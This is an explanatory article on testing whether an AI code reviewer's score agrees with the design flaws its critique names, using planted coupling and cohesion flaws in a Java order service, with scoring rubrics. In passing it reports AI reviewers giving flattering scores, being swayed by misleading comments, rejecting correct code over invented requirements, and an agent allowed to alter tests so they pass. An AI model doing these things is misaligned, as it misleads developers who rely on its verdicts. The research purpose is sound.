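# Whether a model's verdict on a code design matches the flaws it names in free-form review

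## A code review produces a critique and a verdict

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. The reviewer usually writes a critique, which describes in free text what is good and bad in the code, and gives a verdict, which is an overall judgement such as a score, an approval or rejection, or a preference between two versions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do some of this reviewing. They generate both the critique and the verdict as text, but nothing in that process guarantees that the two agree. For example, a model can accurately describe a weakness and then give the code nine out of ten.

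To check whether a model's verdict matches its critique, a tester can add one known design weakness to working code and ask the model to review the code with and without it. The tester then compares the flaws named in each critique with the verdict. The weakness should be in the design because ordinary tests would catch many of the faults that make a program fail, while a reviewer has to find a design weakness by reading the code.

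Software teams already separate the critique from the verdict. At Google, according to the company's book *Software Engineering at Google*, a peer's agreement that a change "looks good" sets a permission bit, and the owner of that part of the codebase separately approves the code as belonging there. The written comments are separate from both approvals. Prompts for models can also separate critique from verdict. *Adversarial Review* (2026), an experiment on finding bugs in which one model criticises another's review, prompts the critic to end its response with exactly one verdict line from a fixed set, which a program can read while discarding everything above it.

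### Design flaws and bugs

A bug makes a program do the wrong thing, such as charging a customer twice or crashing on an empty basket. A design flaw is a weakness in how code is organised that makes the code harder to change, test or understand, even if it runs correctly. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for reviewers, lists design and functionality under separate headings and ranks overall design as the most important thing to cover. Its design questions include two that a reviewer can't answer by running the program: whether the pieces of a change interact sensibly, and whether the change belongs in this codebase or in a library.

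But a design flaw can later turn into a bug. *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) gives an example. A module called READT reads a line from a terminal, and it finds the terminal's address in a variable inside another module, GETCOMM, which fetches commands. This works until a programmer changes the address to use READT with a different terminal, and GETCOMM starts reading from the wrong place. If READT had taken the address as an input, the new use would have been harmless. A reviewer who objects to such a flaw is predicting changes that nobody has requested yet, which is one reason two competent reviewers can see the same flaw and weigh it differently.

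### Coupling, cohesion and code smells

Much of the vocabulary for design flaws goes back to that paper. A module is a named piece of a program that other pieces can call. Coupling is how much modules depend on one another; Stevens and colleagues define it as the strength of the association that a connection creates between two modules. A strongly coupled module is hard to understand or correct by itself, and changing it can force changes elsewhere. If M modules share N variables, a change or an error can spread along N × M × (M − 1) paths, so three modules that share 25 variables have 150 such paths.

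Cohesion is how closely the parts of a single module belong together. The 1974 scale runs from "coincidental", where the parts have no meaningful relationship, up to "functional", where all of them serve one function, such as computing a square root. Suppose a programmer notices the same four unrelated instructions in several places and moves them into one module to avoid repetition. If one caller later needs to read from tape while the others still read from a card, editing the module for that caller breaks it for the rest. On this account, good design means low coupling and high cohesion. Both ideas are still in use. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (Saad, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses them as the basis for testing what models understand about design.

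Programmers also call a sign of a possible design flaw a code smell. Kent Beck coined the term, and *Code smells, explained* (Bergmann, 2026) quotes the definition given by Beck's co-author Martin Fowler: "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the system". Examples include a very long function and the same logic copied into several files. Real Python's *code smell* treats a smell as a hint worth investigating, not a defect to fix on sight. A contributor to C2 Wiki's *Code Smell*, an early page on the term, adds that someone who smells a problem still has to look for exactly what needs fixing. The comment "This class seems tightly coupled" reports a smell. Naming a flaw, as the test requires, means describing it correctly and specifically enough to tell a developer what to change.

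In the chapter of *Refactoring* that made code smells popular, Beck and Fowler don't say how many lines make a function too long. They offer no precise criteria for smells and hold that no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition. But intuitions may differ. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) states that people agree poorly about smells, citing a study by Li and colleagues in which two annotators checked problems that automated tools had flagged. Both annotators confirmed only 62.7% of the sample. That figure seems to reflect false or doubtful alarms from the tools more than disagreement between people, because the annotators matched each other 91% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82, which is high by the usual conventions. Li and colleagues also left out structural smells. For both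 reasons, the study is weak evidence of disagreement about design, though Beck and Fowler's refusal to set thresholds leaves plenty of room for it.

### An order service and its payment gateway

A small example will serve from here on. An online shop has an order service, which takes an order and charges the customer. To do so it needs a payment gateway, the component that sends the charge to a payment company. In the clean variant, which is the version without the planted flaw, the order service receives its gateway through its constructor, the piece of code that runs when the program creates the object:

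```java
public class OrderService {
    private final PaymentGateway gateway;

    public OrderService(PaymentGateway gateway) {
        this.gateway = gateway;
    }

    public Receipt placeOrder(Order order) {
        return gateway.charge(order.customer(), order.total());
    }
}
```

`PaymentGateway` is an interface: it lists the operations that any gateway must offer and leaves open which gateway does the work. In the degraded variant, the order service builds one concrete gateway itself:

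```java
public class OrderService {
    private final PaymentGateway gateway = new CardGateway();

    public OrderService() {}

    public Receipt placeOrder(Order order) {
        return gateway.charge(order.customer(), order.total());
    }
}
```

The two variants behave the same as long as the rest of the program passes the clean one a `CardGateway`: the customer pays the same amount and gets the same receipt. The clean variant depends only on the interface, while the degraded variant also depends on one particular implementation, so a developer who wants another gateway has to edit the order service. That extra dependence is the planted flaw, meaning the known flaw that separates the two variants. Saad and colleagues made the same change to a generic Java class and took care that the altered projects still compiled and passed their tests.

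Passing the gateway in from outside is an example of dependency injection, a name that Fowler chose with other advocates of the technique (*Inversion of Control Containers and the Dependency Injection pattern*, 2004). "Clean" means only that the planted flaw is absent. For instance, neither variant visibly handles a declined card, and a reviewer might fairly criticize both for that. Such a criticism is an off-target finding, which may be correct but concerns something other than the planted flaw.

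Now imagine that a model reviews the degraded variant and writes this:

> The class is short and easy to follow. However, `OrderService` creates its own `CardGateway`, so you cannot change the payment provider without editing this class, or test `placeOrder` without involving the real gateway. Accept a `PaymentGateway` in the constructor instead. **Score: 9/10.**

Reviewing the clean variant separately, the same model writes:

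> The class is short and easy to follow, and it depends on an interface that the caller supplies. **Score: 9/10.**

The first review is a good critique because it identifies the line at issue, gives two consequences and proposes the right fix. But the score drop (the clean variant's score minus the degraded variant's) is zero.

### The four possible outcomes

For the degraded variant, the critique either names the planted flaw or misses it, and the verdict is either unfavourable or favourable. These four combinations have different consequences for a developer who reads only the score and for an automated pipeline that merges code whenever the verdict is good enough.

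| Outcome for the degraded variant | Developer who reads only the score | Pipeline that merges on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw named, verdict unfavourable | Learns that something is wrong, and will find the cause on opening the critique | Holds the code back, with the right repair attached |
| Flaw named, verdict favourable | Sees no reason to open the critique, and so never meets the warning | Merges the flaw, and the warning has no effect |
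| Flaw missed, verdict unfavourable | Learns that something is wrong, but the critique points elsewhere or nowhere | Holds the code back, and the next attempt may carry the same flaw |
| Flaw missed, verdict favourable | Concludes that the code is fine | Merges the flaw, and no warning exists |

A developer who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model overlooked the gateway problem or described it perfectly and then gave a 9. The pipeline also treats the two cases alike, but they need different remedies. A model that overlooks the flaw has to get better at reading code, whereas if a model names the flaw and approves the design anyway, a developer could recover the useful information by reading the critique.

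The table also shows why the critique and verdict can agree without being accurate. A critique that praises everything is consistent with a 9, but both are wrong about the gateway. An unfavourable verdict can also look like a success when it is based on a different complaint. If a model gives the degraded variant a 5 because of its method names, the developer renames the methods and resubmits, but the order service still builds its own gateway. The tester can tell these cases from correct reviews only by checking for the planted flaw, which they know about independently of the model's output.

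Existing research only partly shows how often nobody reads the critique. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes that await merging) received no review, and automated agents accounted for a substantial part of the review activity on the rest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that merge some pull requests without review, 41% of agent-written refactors went in unreviewed, against 25% of agent-written bug fixes. The higher figure for refactors matters here because a refactor changes the design of code and not its behaviour. The same study found that the share of repositories merging all their agent-written changes without review fell steadily over the period. None of these figures counts merges triggered by a model's verdict alone, but they do suggest that we cannot count on a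 human reading a warning inside a critique.

### Why neither output replaces the other

A verdict reduces many observations to one number or word and omits the reasons behind it. Inferring those reasons from the verdict is risky because models sometimes reject code on poor grounds. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a study of functional correctness, classifies cases where models rejected correct code because of invented requirements or minor concerns about speed. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models on bugs in hardware designs, advises teams to verify a reviewer's explanations, especially when the reviewer rejects often.

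A critique has the opposite defect, since it can list problems without weighing them. The sentence about `CardGateway` would fit equally well above a rejection or an approval. Human reviewers can put "Nit:" in front of a comment that the author need not resolve, a convention that george24601 (2019) notes from Google's guide in *The Standard of Code Review*. Without such a label, a reader has to guess how much the objection is meant to count.

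A high score can therefore be consistent with a named flaw, since the flaw may be minor. Willison (2019) quotes Google's rule that reviewers should favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it is imperfect. Tidyverse's *The purpose of code review* adopts the same rule for a family of R packages. A reviewer following it could name the gateway problem and still approve the order service in good faith.

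Fowler's article supports both leniency and strictness about this flaw. His example is a class that lists films and builds its own object for finding them. He calls this "all fine and dandy" while he alone uses the class, but it becomes a problem when friends want a copy and keep their films in a database or behind a web service. He also prefers to avoid inversion of control, the broader technique to which dependency injection belongs, unless he needs it, because it tends to be hard to understand and awkward to debug. A 9 might therefore be about right for a shop with one payment provider and no plans for another. But Fowler also writes that a design has a serious problem if developers cannot easily substitute stand-ins for real services during testing, and an order service that always uses the real gateway seems to have that problem. A 9 looks generous for a shop that wants to test its checkout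 without sending real charges.

The equal scores are harder to defend than the 9 itself. A rule that permits approval of imperfect code does not imply that the degraded variant deserves the same score as the better one, and if a model had to choose between the two, the flaw being small would not justify choosing the degraded one. But a small deduction can disappear on a scale of whole numbers, and a single pair of reviews may differ by chance. The test therefore needs a standard, set in advance, for what verdict the flaw warrants. A verdict counts as flattering only if it is more favorable to the degraded variant than that standard allows.

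## Making a worse version of the code with one known design flaw

A score drop between the two order services is evidence about the gateway only if the services are otherwise identical. To make such a pair, a tester takes working code, makes one change to its design, confirms that the program still behaves as before, removes cues that would reveal the change, and confirms that experienced developers consider the change a flaw. Several research groups have deliberately made code or documents worse to test models. Each group carried out some of these steps, but none of those described here carried out all of them for code design.

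### Choosing code that is sound where the flaw will go

The original code must not already have the flaw that the change will add. Saad and colleagues searched 210 open-source Java projects for classes that receive their dependencies from outside. They accepted a class only if every parameter used for this was an interface or an abstract class (a type that leaves at least part of the implementation open), which lowers the risk of mistaking an ordinary parameter for an injected dependency. For changes to cohesion, they used YALCOM, a measure of how poorly a class holds together, and took only classes that scored zero and had more than two methods.

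Larger codebases have more places to plant a flaw, but an automated search may not cover them evenly. In *SmellBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted code smells in seven well-known Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, to test whether coding agents (models that can search, edit and run files by themselves) could remove them. They kept only files longer than 500 lines and had an agent propose five locations for a given smell, with at most two per file. They argue that without such limits, the agent would favour the files it opened first.

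Models have probably read well-known projects in training. Saad and colleagues point out that transformed code is new to the model, but in a pair only the degraded variant is new. A model that scores the clean variant higher may just be recognising a familiar file. Using unpublished code avoids this problem.

### Four changes to a Java class

Saad and colleagues used a program to make their changes, which let them produce thousands of examples. Their direct instantiation change produced the degraded order service. For this change, the program deletes the constructor's parameters, picks a concrete implementation at random and creates it inside the class.

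In another version, the constructor keeps its parameter but ignores it:

```java
public OrderService(PaymentGateway gateway) {
    this.gateway = new CardGateway();
}
```

Saad and colleagues consider this a less explicit sign of tight coupling, since the first line still looks like dependency injection. But it gives the worse version a second flaw, an ignored parameter, which a reviewer could object to without noticing the coupling. The ignored parameter can also cause a bug, because the shop will charge cards even if a caller passes in a gateway for bank transfers.

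The dependence can also sit behind a factory, which is code whose job is to create objects:

```java
// in OrderService
public OrderService(PaymentGateway gateway) {
    this.gateway = CardGateway.createInstance();
}

// in CardGateway
public static CardGateway createInstance() {
    return new CardGateway();
}
```

The order service no longer uses `new`, but it still depends on `CardGateway` by name. The ignored parameter is also there, although a tester could remove it. When there was little other code around, the models that Saad and colleagues tested did about equally well on all three versions.

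The remaining change lowers cohesion. The program copies a cohesive class and adds methods from one or more unrelated classes, along with any fields those methods use. The order service is too small to have met the entry conditions, but it can show the result:

```java
public class GeneratedClass1a2b3c4d {
    private final PaymentGateway gateway;
    private int maxWidth = 200;

    public GeneratedClass1a2b3c4d(PaymentGateway gateway) {
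        this.gateway = gateway;
    }

    public Receipt placeOrder(Order order) {
        return gateway.charge(order.customer(), order.total());
    }

    public int thumbnailWidth(int width) {
        return Math.min(width, maxWidth);
    }
}
```

To check the result, Saad and colleagues draw each method and field as a point, with a line wherever a method uses a field or calls another method. The points should form separate groups, one for the original class and one for each source of foreign methods. Here `placeOrder` connects to `gateway`, `thumbnailWidth` connects to `maxWidth`, and no line joins the two groups.

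### What skeletonised code leaves out

The odd class name in that example is a control. If a class named `OrderService` resizes pictures, the mismatch with its name reveals the flaw, so Saad and colleagues used a random name to make the model rely on the structure. They also shuffled the order of methods or classes, and combined only classes with no common ancestor, because inherited behaviour could make unrelated methods look related. In the coupling examples, they deleted comments and removed object creation from the surrounding classes so that the planted dependence was the only visible one of its kind.

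Their most drastic control was to skeletonise the classes in the coupling examples, cutting methods down to their signatures. Constructors apparently stayed whole, because otherwise the planted line would not be visible. Removing the method bodies keeps the prompt short and rules out coupling from elsewhere in the code, which suits a study concerned only with which classes depend tightly on which.

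A skeleton isn't enough for a verdict. In a skeleton of the order service, `placeOrder` would have no body, so a reviewer couldn't tell how the class uses the gateway or how much work it would take to replace it. The reviewer might also mark both variants down for being unfinished, leaving less room for the planted flaw to lower the score. And the flaw would be easier to find in a skeleton than among several hundred lines of ordinary code. A test of verdicts should therefore keep the method bodies, even though they add noise.

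### Checking that the program still behaves the same

A test of verdicts needs the compile-and-test check that Saad and colleagues ran, though a model could answer their own questions without running any code. If the change breaks the program, a low score may be a fair response to the bug rather than a judgment of the design.

Passing tests are only partial evidence that the code's behavior is unchanged, especially when a program picks the concrete implementation at random. Suppose the shop normally uses a `CardGateway` and the program inserts a `VoucherGateway`. If no test checks how the customer paid, every test passes even though the shop's behavior has changed. The tester should insert the implementation that the shop already uses.

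Lin and colleagues built a more selective check. They measured which tests run the altered methods, ran up to ten of those tests per method, and returned any failures to the agent with the error messages. They discarded a case if it failed again or if no relevant test existed. The 294 remaining cases have 23 tests each on average. However, the repair prompt weakens the check by allowing the agent to "adjust test-related code if needed". If an agent changes a test to make it pass, the pass no longer shows that behaviour stayed the same. It is safer to run identical tests on both variants without giving the agent access to them.

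Direct instantiation makes it awkward to run the same unit tests on both versions. A unit test for the clean order service would pass a stand-in gateway to the constructor, so it won't compile against the degraded variant, whose constructor takes no arguments. This failure comes from the planted flaw and doesn't show that the shop behaves differently for customers. To compare behaviour, the tester has to test from outside the order service, for example by placing the same order through the shop's public interface in each version and comparing the charges and receipts.

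### Smells spread across a repository

The gateway flaw takes up a line or two, whereas an average SmellBench case changes about 230 lines in roughly four files, because many smells exist only in the relations between files. The benchmark covers seven types of smell, including feature envy, where a method relies mostly on another class's data, and shotgun surgery, where a single change requires edits in many places. An agent writes each smell into the original code from a description, so Lin and colleagues can add new types without programming a new transformation.

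They also set three levels of difficulty. Easy feature envy spans two files and reads the other class's data openly. The hard version spans four or more files, disguises the dependence as a deliberate pattern and includes at least one red herring. The hard version is closer than a skeleton to what reviewers meet in practice, but it gives the tester much less control. A red herring can lead to off-target findings, and when the score falls after a change of 230 lines, the tester can't easily tell which lines lowered it. The small edit is the better choice for a first test of verdicts. Larger cases can then show whether the result holds in realistic code.

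### Grading how bad the flaw is

The levels in SmellBench combine the size of a flaw with how well it is hidden. But a verdict should depend on how much harm the flaw does, and testing this requires versions that get progressively worse. In *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) built such series at IBM for tasks in COBOL, an old business programming language. Each series has three outputs of decreasing quality, which a good judge should score in that order.

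They lowered quality in three ways. For translations from COBOL to Java, they used progressively smaller models. For summaries of programs, they copied the first part of a good summary and then steered the model toward less likely words. Copying 70% gave the middle version and copying 40% gave the worst. For COBOL written from instructions, they had a model insert two errors, such as misspelling a command, and then change half the names in the result. These are mostly faults of function or fact, so they don't test design, but a design flaw could be graded in the same way. In an order system, one class might build its own `CardGateway` in the mildest version, three classes in the next, and every class that charges a customer in the worst.

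Fandina and colleagues score a judge by the share of pairs in which it gives the better output a strictly higher score. A judge that gives three versions, from best to worst, 7, 7 and 4 orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the other, so it scores 2/3. Because ties don't count as correct, a judge that gives everything the same score gets 0. By this measure, the two 9s for the order service count as a failure.

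Their quality check would be a mistake in a test for flattering verdicts. Two strong models scored every output, and the researchers kept only the series whose average scores never rose as quality was meant to fall. This left 147 of 285 series in the first set of summaries. The check removes outputs that aren't really worse, but it also removes worse outputs that models overrate, which a test for flattery needs to include. The two models that filtered the summaries were also among the six under test, which may have helped them. People should decide which variant is worse, or the tester should build the variants so that one is known to be worse.

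### Comments, names and length can move a verdict

Two versions of the code that behave identically can still differ in ways that sway a model. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, 2025) tested this with solutions to programming-contest problems. They took 200 problems for each of five languages, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked models whether the code was correct. They then edited the code without changing its results and asked again.

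Comments had the largest effects. When a comment misdescribed the task, GPT-4o accepted 59.8% of the correct Java programs, down from 86.5%. The comment "correct code" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more lenient. It accepted 79.3% of the correct Java programs, up from 61.7%, but rejected only 65.5% of the incorrect ones, down from 84.8%. Comments that presented the author as a beginner generally made the judges harsher.

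Moon and colleagues also replaced meaningful variable names with 24 random letters, which makes code harder for people to read. In 80% of the comparisons, the judges became more inclined to call the code correct. Adding unused code had a similar effect, but only in larger amounts. One function that the program never calls had no consistent effect on verdicts. With eight such functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of the correct Python programs, up from 80%, and rejected only 47% of the incorrect ones, down from 64%. Having the model write test cases before judging roughly halved the average shift on incorrect programs, from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but reduced the shift on correct programs only from 5.2 to 4.2.

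These experiments concern correctness, and the judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for design reviews by current models. They do show which differences a tester can't assume are harmless. Low cohesion is especially hard to isolate, because adding foreign methods to a class makes it longer as well as worse. The worse design could lower the score while the extra length raises it. If the two effects cancelled, the score wouldn't drop, and the verdict would look flattering even though the model had responded to the flaw.

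Planted code may also look artificial. To test this for *WitnessGym*, a benchmark of injected bugs, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) paired 700 injected bugs with real historical bugs from the same projects, matched for size, and asked two models which looked more realistic. The models picked the historical bug about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. To check that the models could spot clumsy work, Qi and colleagues added needless helper functions, redundant wrappers or unnatural comments to 100 of the injected bugs. The models then chose correctly in 92% and 84.5% of judgements. A tester could run the same comparison with planted and naturally occurring design flaws, but would need different additions to check the models, since needless helpers and redundant wrappers are themselves design flaws.

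### What the two variants must share

Together, these experiments suggest what a pair has to hold constant.

| Keep the same in both variants | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Behaviour, under identical tests | The model lowers its score because of a bug |
| Names, comments and formatting | The model responds to wording instead of structure |
| Length, as far as the flaw allows | A longer class gains or loses points for its size |
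| Surrounding code and its order | The flaw is easier to see in one variant than in the other |
| The stated purpose of the code | The flaw matters in one variant and not in the other |
| The model, its settings and the request | The difference comes from the way the tester asked |

A control can itself introduce a difference between the two variants. If only the degraded class gets a random name, the name marks it out, so both need one. Comments can cause the same problem. The sample class that Saad and colleagues start from has a comment above its constructor describing it as dependency injection. The comment would be false if it stayed after the change, and misleading comments were among the strongest influences that Moon and colleagues found. A tester who deletes the comment should delete it from both variants.

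When introducing a flaw requires adding code, a third version helps separate the effect of the flaw from the effect of the extra code. Alongside the clean order service and the one with `thumbnailWidth`, the tester writes a neutral version with an added method of the same length that belongs there, such as one that refunds an order. Suppose the clean version scores 9, the neutral version 8 and the degraded version 6. The degraded version scores 3 points below the clean one, but the neutral addition also lowers the score by 1, so the tester attributes the other 2 points to the design flaw. This is an approximation, because it assumes that the two effects add up.

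### The clean variant may have flaws too

One objection is that no real code is free of design flaws. Lin and colleagues concede that the projects they used may already contain smells such as overgrown classes. When an automated judge assessed the original code as if it were a repair of the planted smell, it gave average marks of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1. Lin and colleagues attribute the missing points to the judge's caution. The high marks are weak evidence that the rest of the code is clean, because the judge was assessing whether the planted smell had gone.

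The comparison only requires the clean variant to be better in one known respect. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to research plans in *Tampered ML*. The original plan may have weaknesses, as long as the altered plan is less sound where they edited it. In the order service, neither variant handles declined cards, so that flaw can't explain a difference between their scores.

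Faults that both variants share can still distort the comparison in two situations. If the code is so poor that the clean variant scores 1 out of 10, the degraded variant cannot score lower. If the clean variant already contains the same kind of flaw elsewhere, the planted one adds little. For example, if five other classes in a shop's code build their own gateways, a critique that complains about hard-wired gateways might not be about the order service. The tester should search the clean variant for the planted kind of flaw, and replace code that scores near the bottom before the flaw is planted.

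### Developers may not agree that the change is a flaw

The more fundamental objection is that an increase in coupling may not matter. Saad and colleagues regard their coupling examples as valid by construction, because undoing dependency injection makes a class depend on a concrete implementation. That shows the coupling increased, but Fowler himself was content with a hard-wired object while he was the only user of his program. Validity by construction is enough for testing whether models can recognise coupling, but researchers who call a verdict flattering need people to confirm that it should have been lower.

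*On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a small version of that check for written requirements. One author rewrote requirements to contain a particular smell, and another independently confirmed that the smell was the intended one, that the rewrite had introduced no other defect, and that the text was still realistic. The same questions suit code, but knowing which version is meant to be worse could bias a colleague's answers. Developers from outside the project should therefore first compare the versions without labels, say which design they would rather maintain, and explain why. The tester should reveal the planted flaw only after that, and then ask how serious it is.

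Some changes will fail to make the design clearly worse. In a human check by Ebadian and colleagues, reviewers judged 86% of pairs valid. In the disputed cases, they mostly agreed that the edit had altered the plan but doubted that it had made the plan clearly worse, and some saw a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. Disputes about code design are likely to take the same form.

The tester can narrow such disputes by stating what the code is for. If both variants come with a note that the shop will add a second payment provider next month, few developers would defend the hard-wired gateway. But the note also draws the model's attention to the gateway, which makes the review less open. The hint is weaker if the note lists the new provider among several of the shop's plans. If developers still disagree, the tester can use the pair to check whether the critique mentions the dependence, but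 the same score for both variants is not evidence of flattery.

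## Scoring whether the critique names the planted flaw

Once the tester has a sound pair of order services and a model's review of each, they have to decide whether a critique names the planted flaw. Some critiques make this easy by stating that `OrderService` creates its own `CardGateway`. Others say that testing is awkward without explaining why, or mention "coupling" without saying where it is. If the tester judges these case by case, their standard may shift, and they may read a critique more generously when a low score follows it. The tester therefore writes a rubric for what counts before reading any review.

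### A rubric for the order service

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Location | The critique points to `OrderService` and its gateway. It needn't give a line number. |
| Mechanism | It objects that the class creates or chooses a concrete gateway itself instead of receiving one. |
| Consequence | A new payment provider means editing `OrderService`, or a test of `placeOrder` can't use a stand-in. The tester records this but doesn't require it. |
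| Accepted paraphrases | "Hard-codes `CardGateway`"; "inject the gateway"; "the caller can't supply its own gateway"; "depends on the implementation instead of the interface" |
| Earns nothing | Declined cards, method names, missing comments, the empty constructor, and general remarks about coupling or good design |

The rubric requires the location and the mechanism because a developer needs both to know what to change. It also requires an objection, so a critique that praises the class because it "conveniently creates its own gateway" doesn't count as naming a flaw, even though its facts are right.

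The empty constructor is on the list because the planted change introduced it. The degraded variant contains `public OrderService() {}`, which Java would supply anyway, and the clean variant doesn't. A reviewer can fairly call that line redundant, but because the complaint can only arise for the degraded variant, a careless scorer would count it as a detection of the planted flaw.

The rubric needs a separate row for paraphrases because a reviewer can name the flaw in words the tester didn't think of. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a code review benchmark, tested BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text. BLEU's agreement with human preferences between reviews was worse than chance, with a kappa between −0.35 and −0.41. If a review contains a good paraphrase that the rubric lacks, the tester can add it, but then has to regrade every review with the updated rubric.

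The opposite mistake is to give credit for pointing to the right place. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models real changes that introduced security vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A finding earned credit only if it explained what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition it violates. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported on a file that held the flaw but described a different mechanism, so scoring by file would have counted all of these misses as catches.

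A critique of the gateway can also point to the right line but miss the flaw. Suppose it objects that `new CardGateway()` "opens a connection for every order, which will be slow". Java runs that line once for each `OrderService` object, not once for each order. A developer who believed the critique might share one gateway between objects, but the class would still choose its own payment provider.

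Yang and colleagues used a model to grade the findings. For each vulnerability, the model first wrote three to six criteria and then compared the findings with them. But the findings were already in its input and could have influenced the criteria, a problem that writing the rubric in advance avoids.

### Four sample critiques

The table applies the rubric to four critiques of the degraded variant under three scoring rules. The last column uses a five-step scale from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares the reasons models give for preferring one answer over another with the reasons people gave.

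| Critique | Hit or miss | Three levels | Scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: "`OrderService` builds its own `CardGateway`, so a second provider means editing this class. Pass the gateway in." | Hit | Caught | 1 |
| Partial: "`placeOrder` is hard to unit-test because every call reaches the real payment provider." | Miss | Partly caught | 0.25 or 0.5 |
| Generic: "The class is tightly coupled and needs a cleaner architecture." | Miss | Missed | 0 |
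| Off-target: "`placeOrder` doesn't handle a declined card." | Miss | Missed | 0 |

The partial critique describes a real consequence of the flaw but not its cause. A developer might respond by pointing the tests at the payment company's practice server, which would make the tests safe to run but leave the design unchanged.

The generic critique is true, since the class is tightly coupled, but it scores zero because it would fit many other classes and doesn't identify what this one is coupled to. Wang and colleagues' grading prompt also gives zero to a vague description that doesn't locate the problem.

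The off-target critique may be the most useful of the four to a shop that is about to open. Its score of zero reflects only that it doesn't name the planted flaw, not how useful the review is.

### Hit or miss

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, wrote a prompt for grading whether an explanation identifies a planted error. For questions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics, a model has to choose between a correct answer and one with a single planted error, and explain its choice. A second model then grades the explanation, using the question, both answers and the type of error. The score is 1 if the explanation points out the specific error, and 0 if it says only that one answer is better or identifies some other error.

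These rules carry over to code with little change:

> You will see two versions of a class, a description of the design flaw that only one of them has, and a review of one version. Decide whether the review names this flaw. Answer 1 if the review objects, in any wording, that `OrderService` creates or chooses its own gateway. Answer 0 if it makes only a general remark about coupling, testability or design, or if it raises a different problem, even a real one or one on the same line. Copy out the words you based your answer on.

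This version replaces the original prompt's one-sentence reason with a copy of the words that decided the grade, so a person can check the grade in a few seconds.

Li, Liu and colleagues grade an explanation only if the verdict that came with it was correct, which suits their question of whether a right choice has a sound reason behind it. In a test for flattering verdicts, that rule would exclude the most relevant cases, where the critique is accurate but the verdict is too kind. The tester therefore has to grade every critique, regardless of its verdict.

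A yes-or-no question about a known defect also seems easier to grade reliably than the overall quality of a review. For *SWR-Bench*, three human experts and three model graders independently annotated 100 review reports. Kappa for whether a report hit the known problem was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of graders. In a separate comparison of reviews, a grader that counted hits agreed with human preferences at 0.53 to 0.62, about as well as people agreed with one another, while a grader that gave quality scores agreed at only 0.31 to 0.45. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, quality scores reached 0.55 to 0.60 and hit-or-miss grading reached 0.67 with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. Both benchmarks cover code review in general, so agreement about design flaws could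 be lower.

### Partial credit

A three-level scale keeps the information in a critique like the one about unit tests, but it is difficult to decide how much credit the middle level should get. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a good critique into key points and gives each point one of three labels: correctly covered, missing or incomplete, or misstated. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, in that order, the score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e), so a misstated point lowers the score more than a missing or incomplete one.

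This formula can score a critique too high when applied to the gateway. Suppose the tester treats location, mechanism and consequence as three key points. The critique about a connection for every order gets the location right, misstates the mechanism and omits the consequence. With m, u and e all equal to 1, it scores 0.4, although it would lead the developer to attempt the wrong repair. The points aren't equally important, and a critique that doesn't give the correct mechanism hasn't named the flaw, even if it covers the other points.

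Finer scales also leave more room for disagreement. On Wang and colleagues' scale, a reason scores 0.25 if it mentions only some elements of the reference and 0.5 if it gives a related analysis but misses key steps. Two careful graders could score the unit-testing critique differently.

For these reasons, the main measure should be hit or miss, with the number of partly caught flaws reported beside it. Averaging full and partial catches into one score would hide a difference that matters to developers, because two partial explanations could score the same as one full explanation without telling a developer what to change. The tester can calculate the final result twice, counting partly caught flaws first as misses and then as hits. If a model appears to flatter the design only under the second count, the evidence depends on critiques that only partly identified the flaw.

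### Matching several complaints to several flaws

In a larger test, the tester might plant two flaws in one class, for example by making the order service build its own gateway and also resize pictures. The tester then needs a rule for which complaint counts as naming which flaw. Without one, the tester could count a single broad complaint as naming both.

Wang and colleagues use one-to-one matching. A grader scores every pairing of a reference point with a point from the model, and the method then picks the set of pairings with the highest total, using each point at most once. Suppose that the grader gives these scores:

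| Point in the critique | Builds its own gateway | Resizes pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "The class builds its own `CardGateway` and also resizes pictures." | 1 | 0.75 |
| "Tests of `placeOrder` can't replace `CardGateway`." | 0.75 | 0 |

Matching the first complaint to the gateway leaves the second unmatched, so the total is 1. Matching the first to the pictures and the second to the gateway gives 1.5, the highest possible total. Dividing that by the number of reference points, two, gives a score of 0.75. If the first complaint could count twice, the score would be (1 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.875.

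But the first complaint names both flaws, and it loses credit only because the model put them in one sentence. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by having models list their reasons as separate points. In a free-form critique, the tester has to split sentences that name more than one flaw before matching. The tester should not separate a flaw from its consequence, however. If one sentence says that the class creates its gateway and the next says what follows from that, they form a single complaint.

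Matching also stops repetition from inflating the count. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares model comments with those that human reviewers left on the same pull request, and lets each human comment match only one model comment. Under this rule, three complaints about the gateway count as one catch. With only one planted flaw, matching reduces to picking the complaint that best matches the flaw, which is another reason to plant flaws one at a time.

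### Scoring the clean variant

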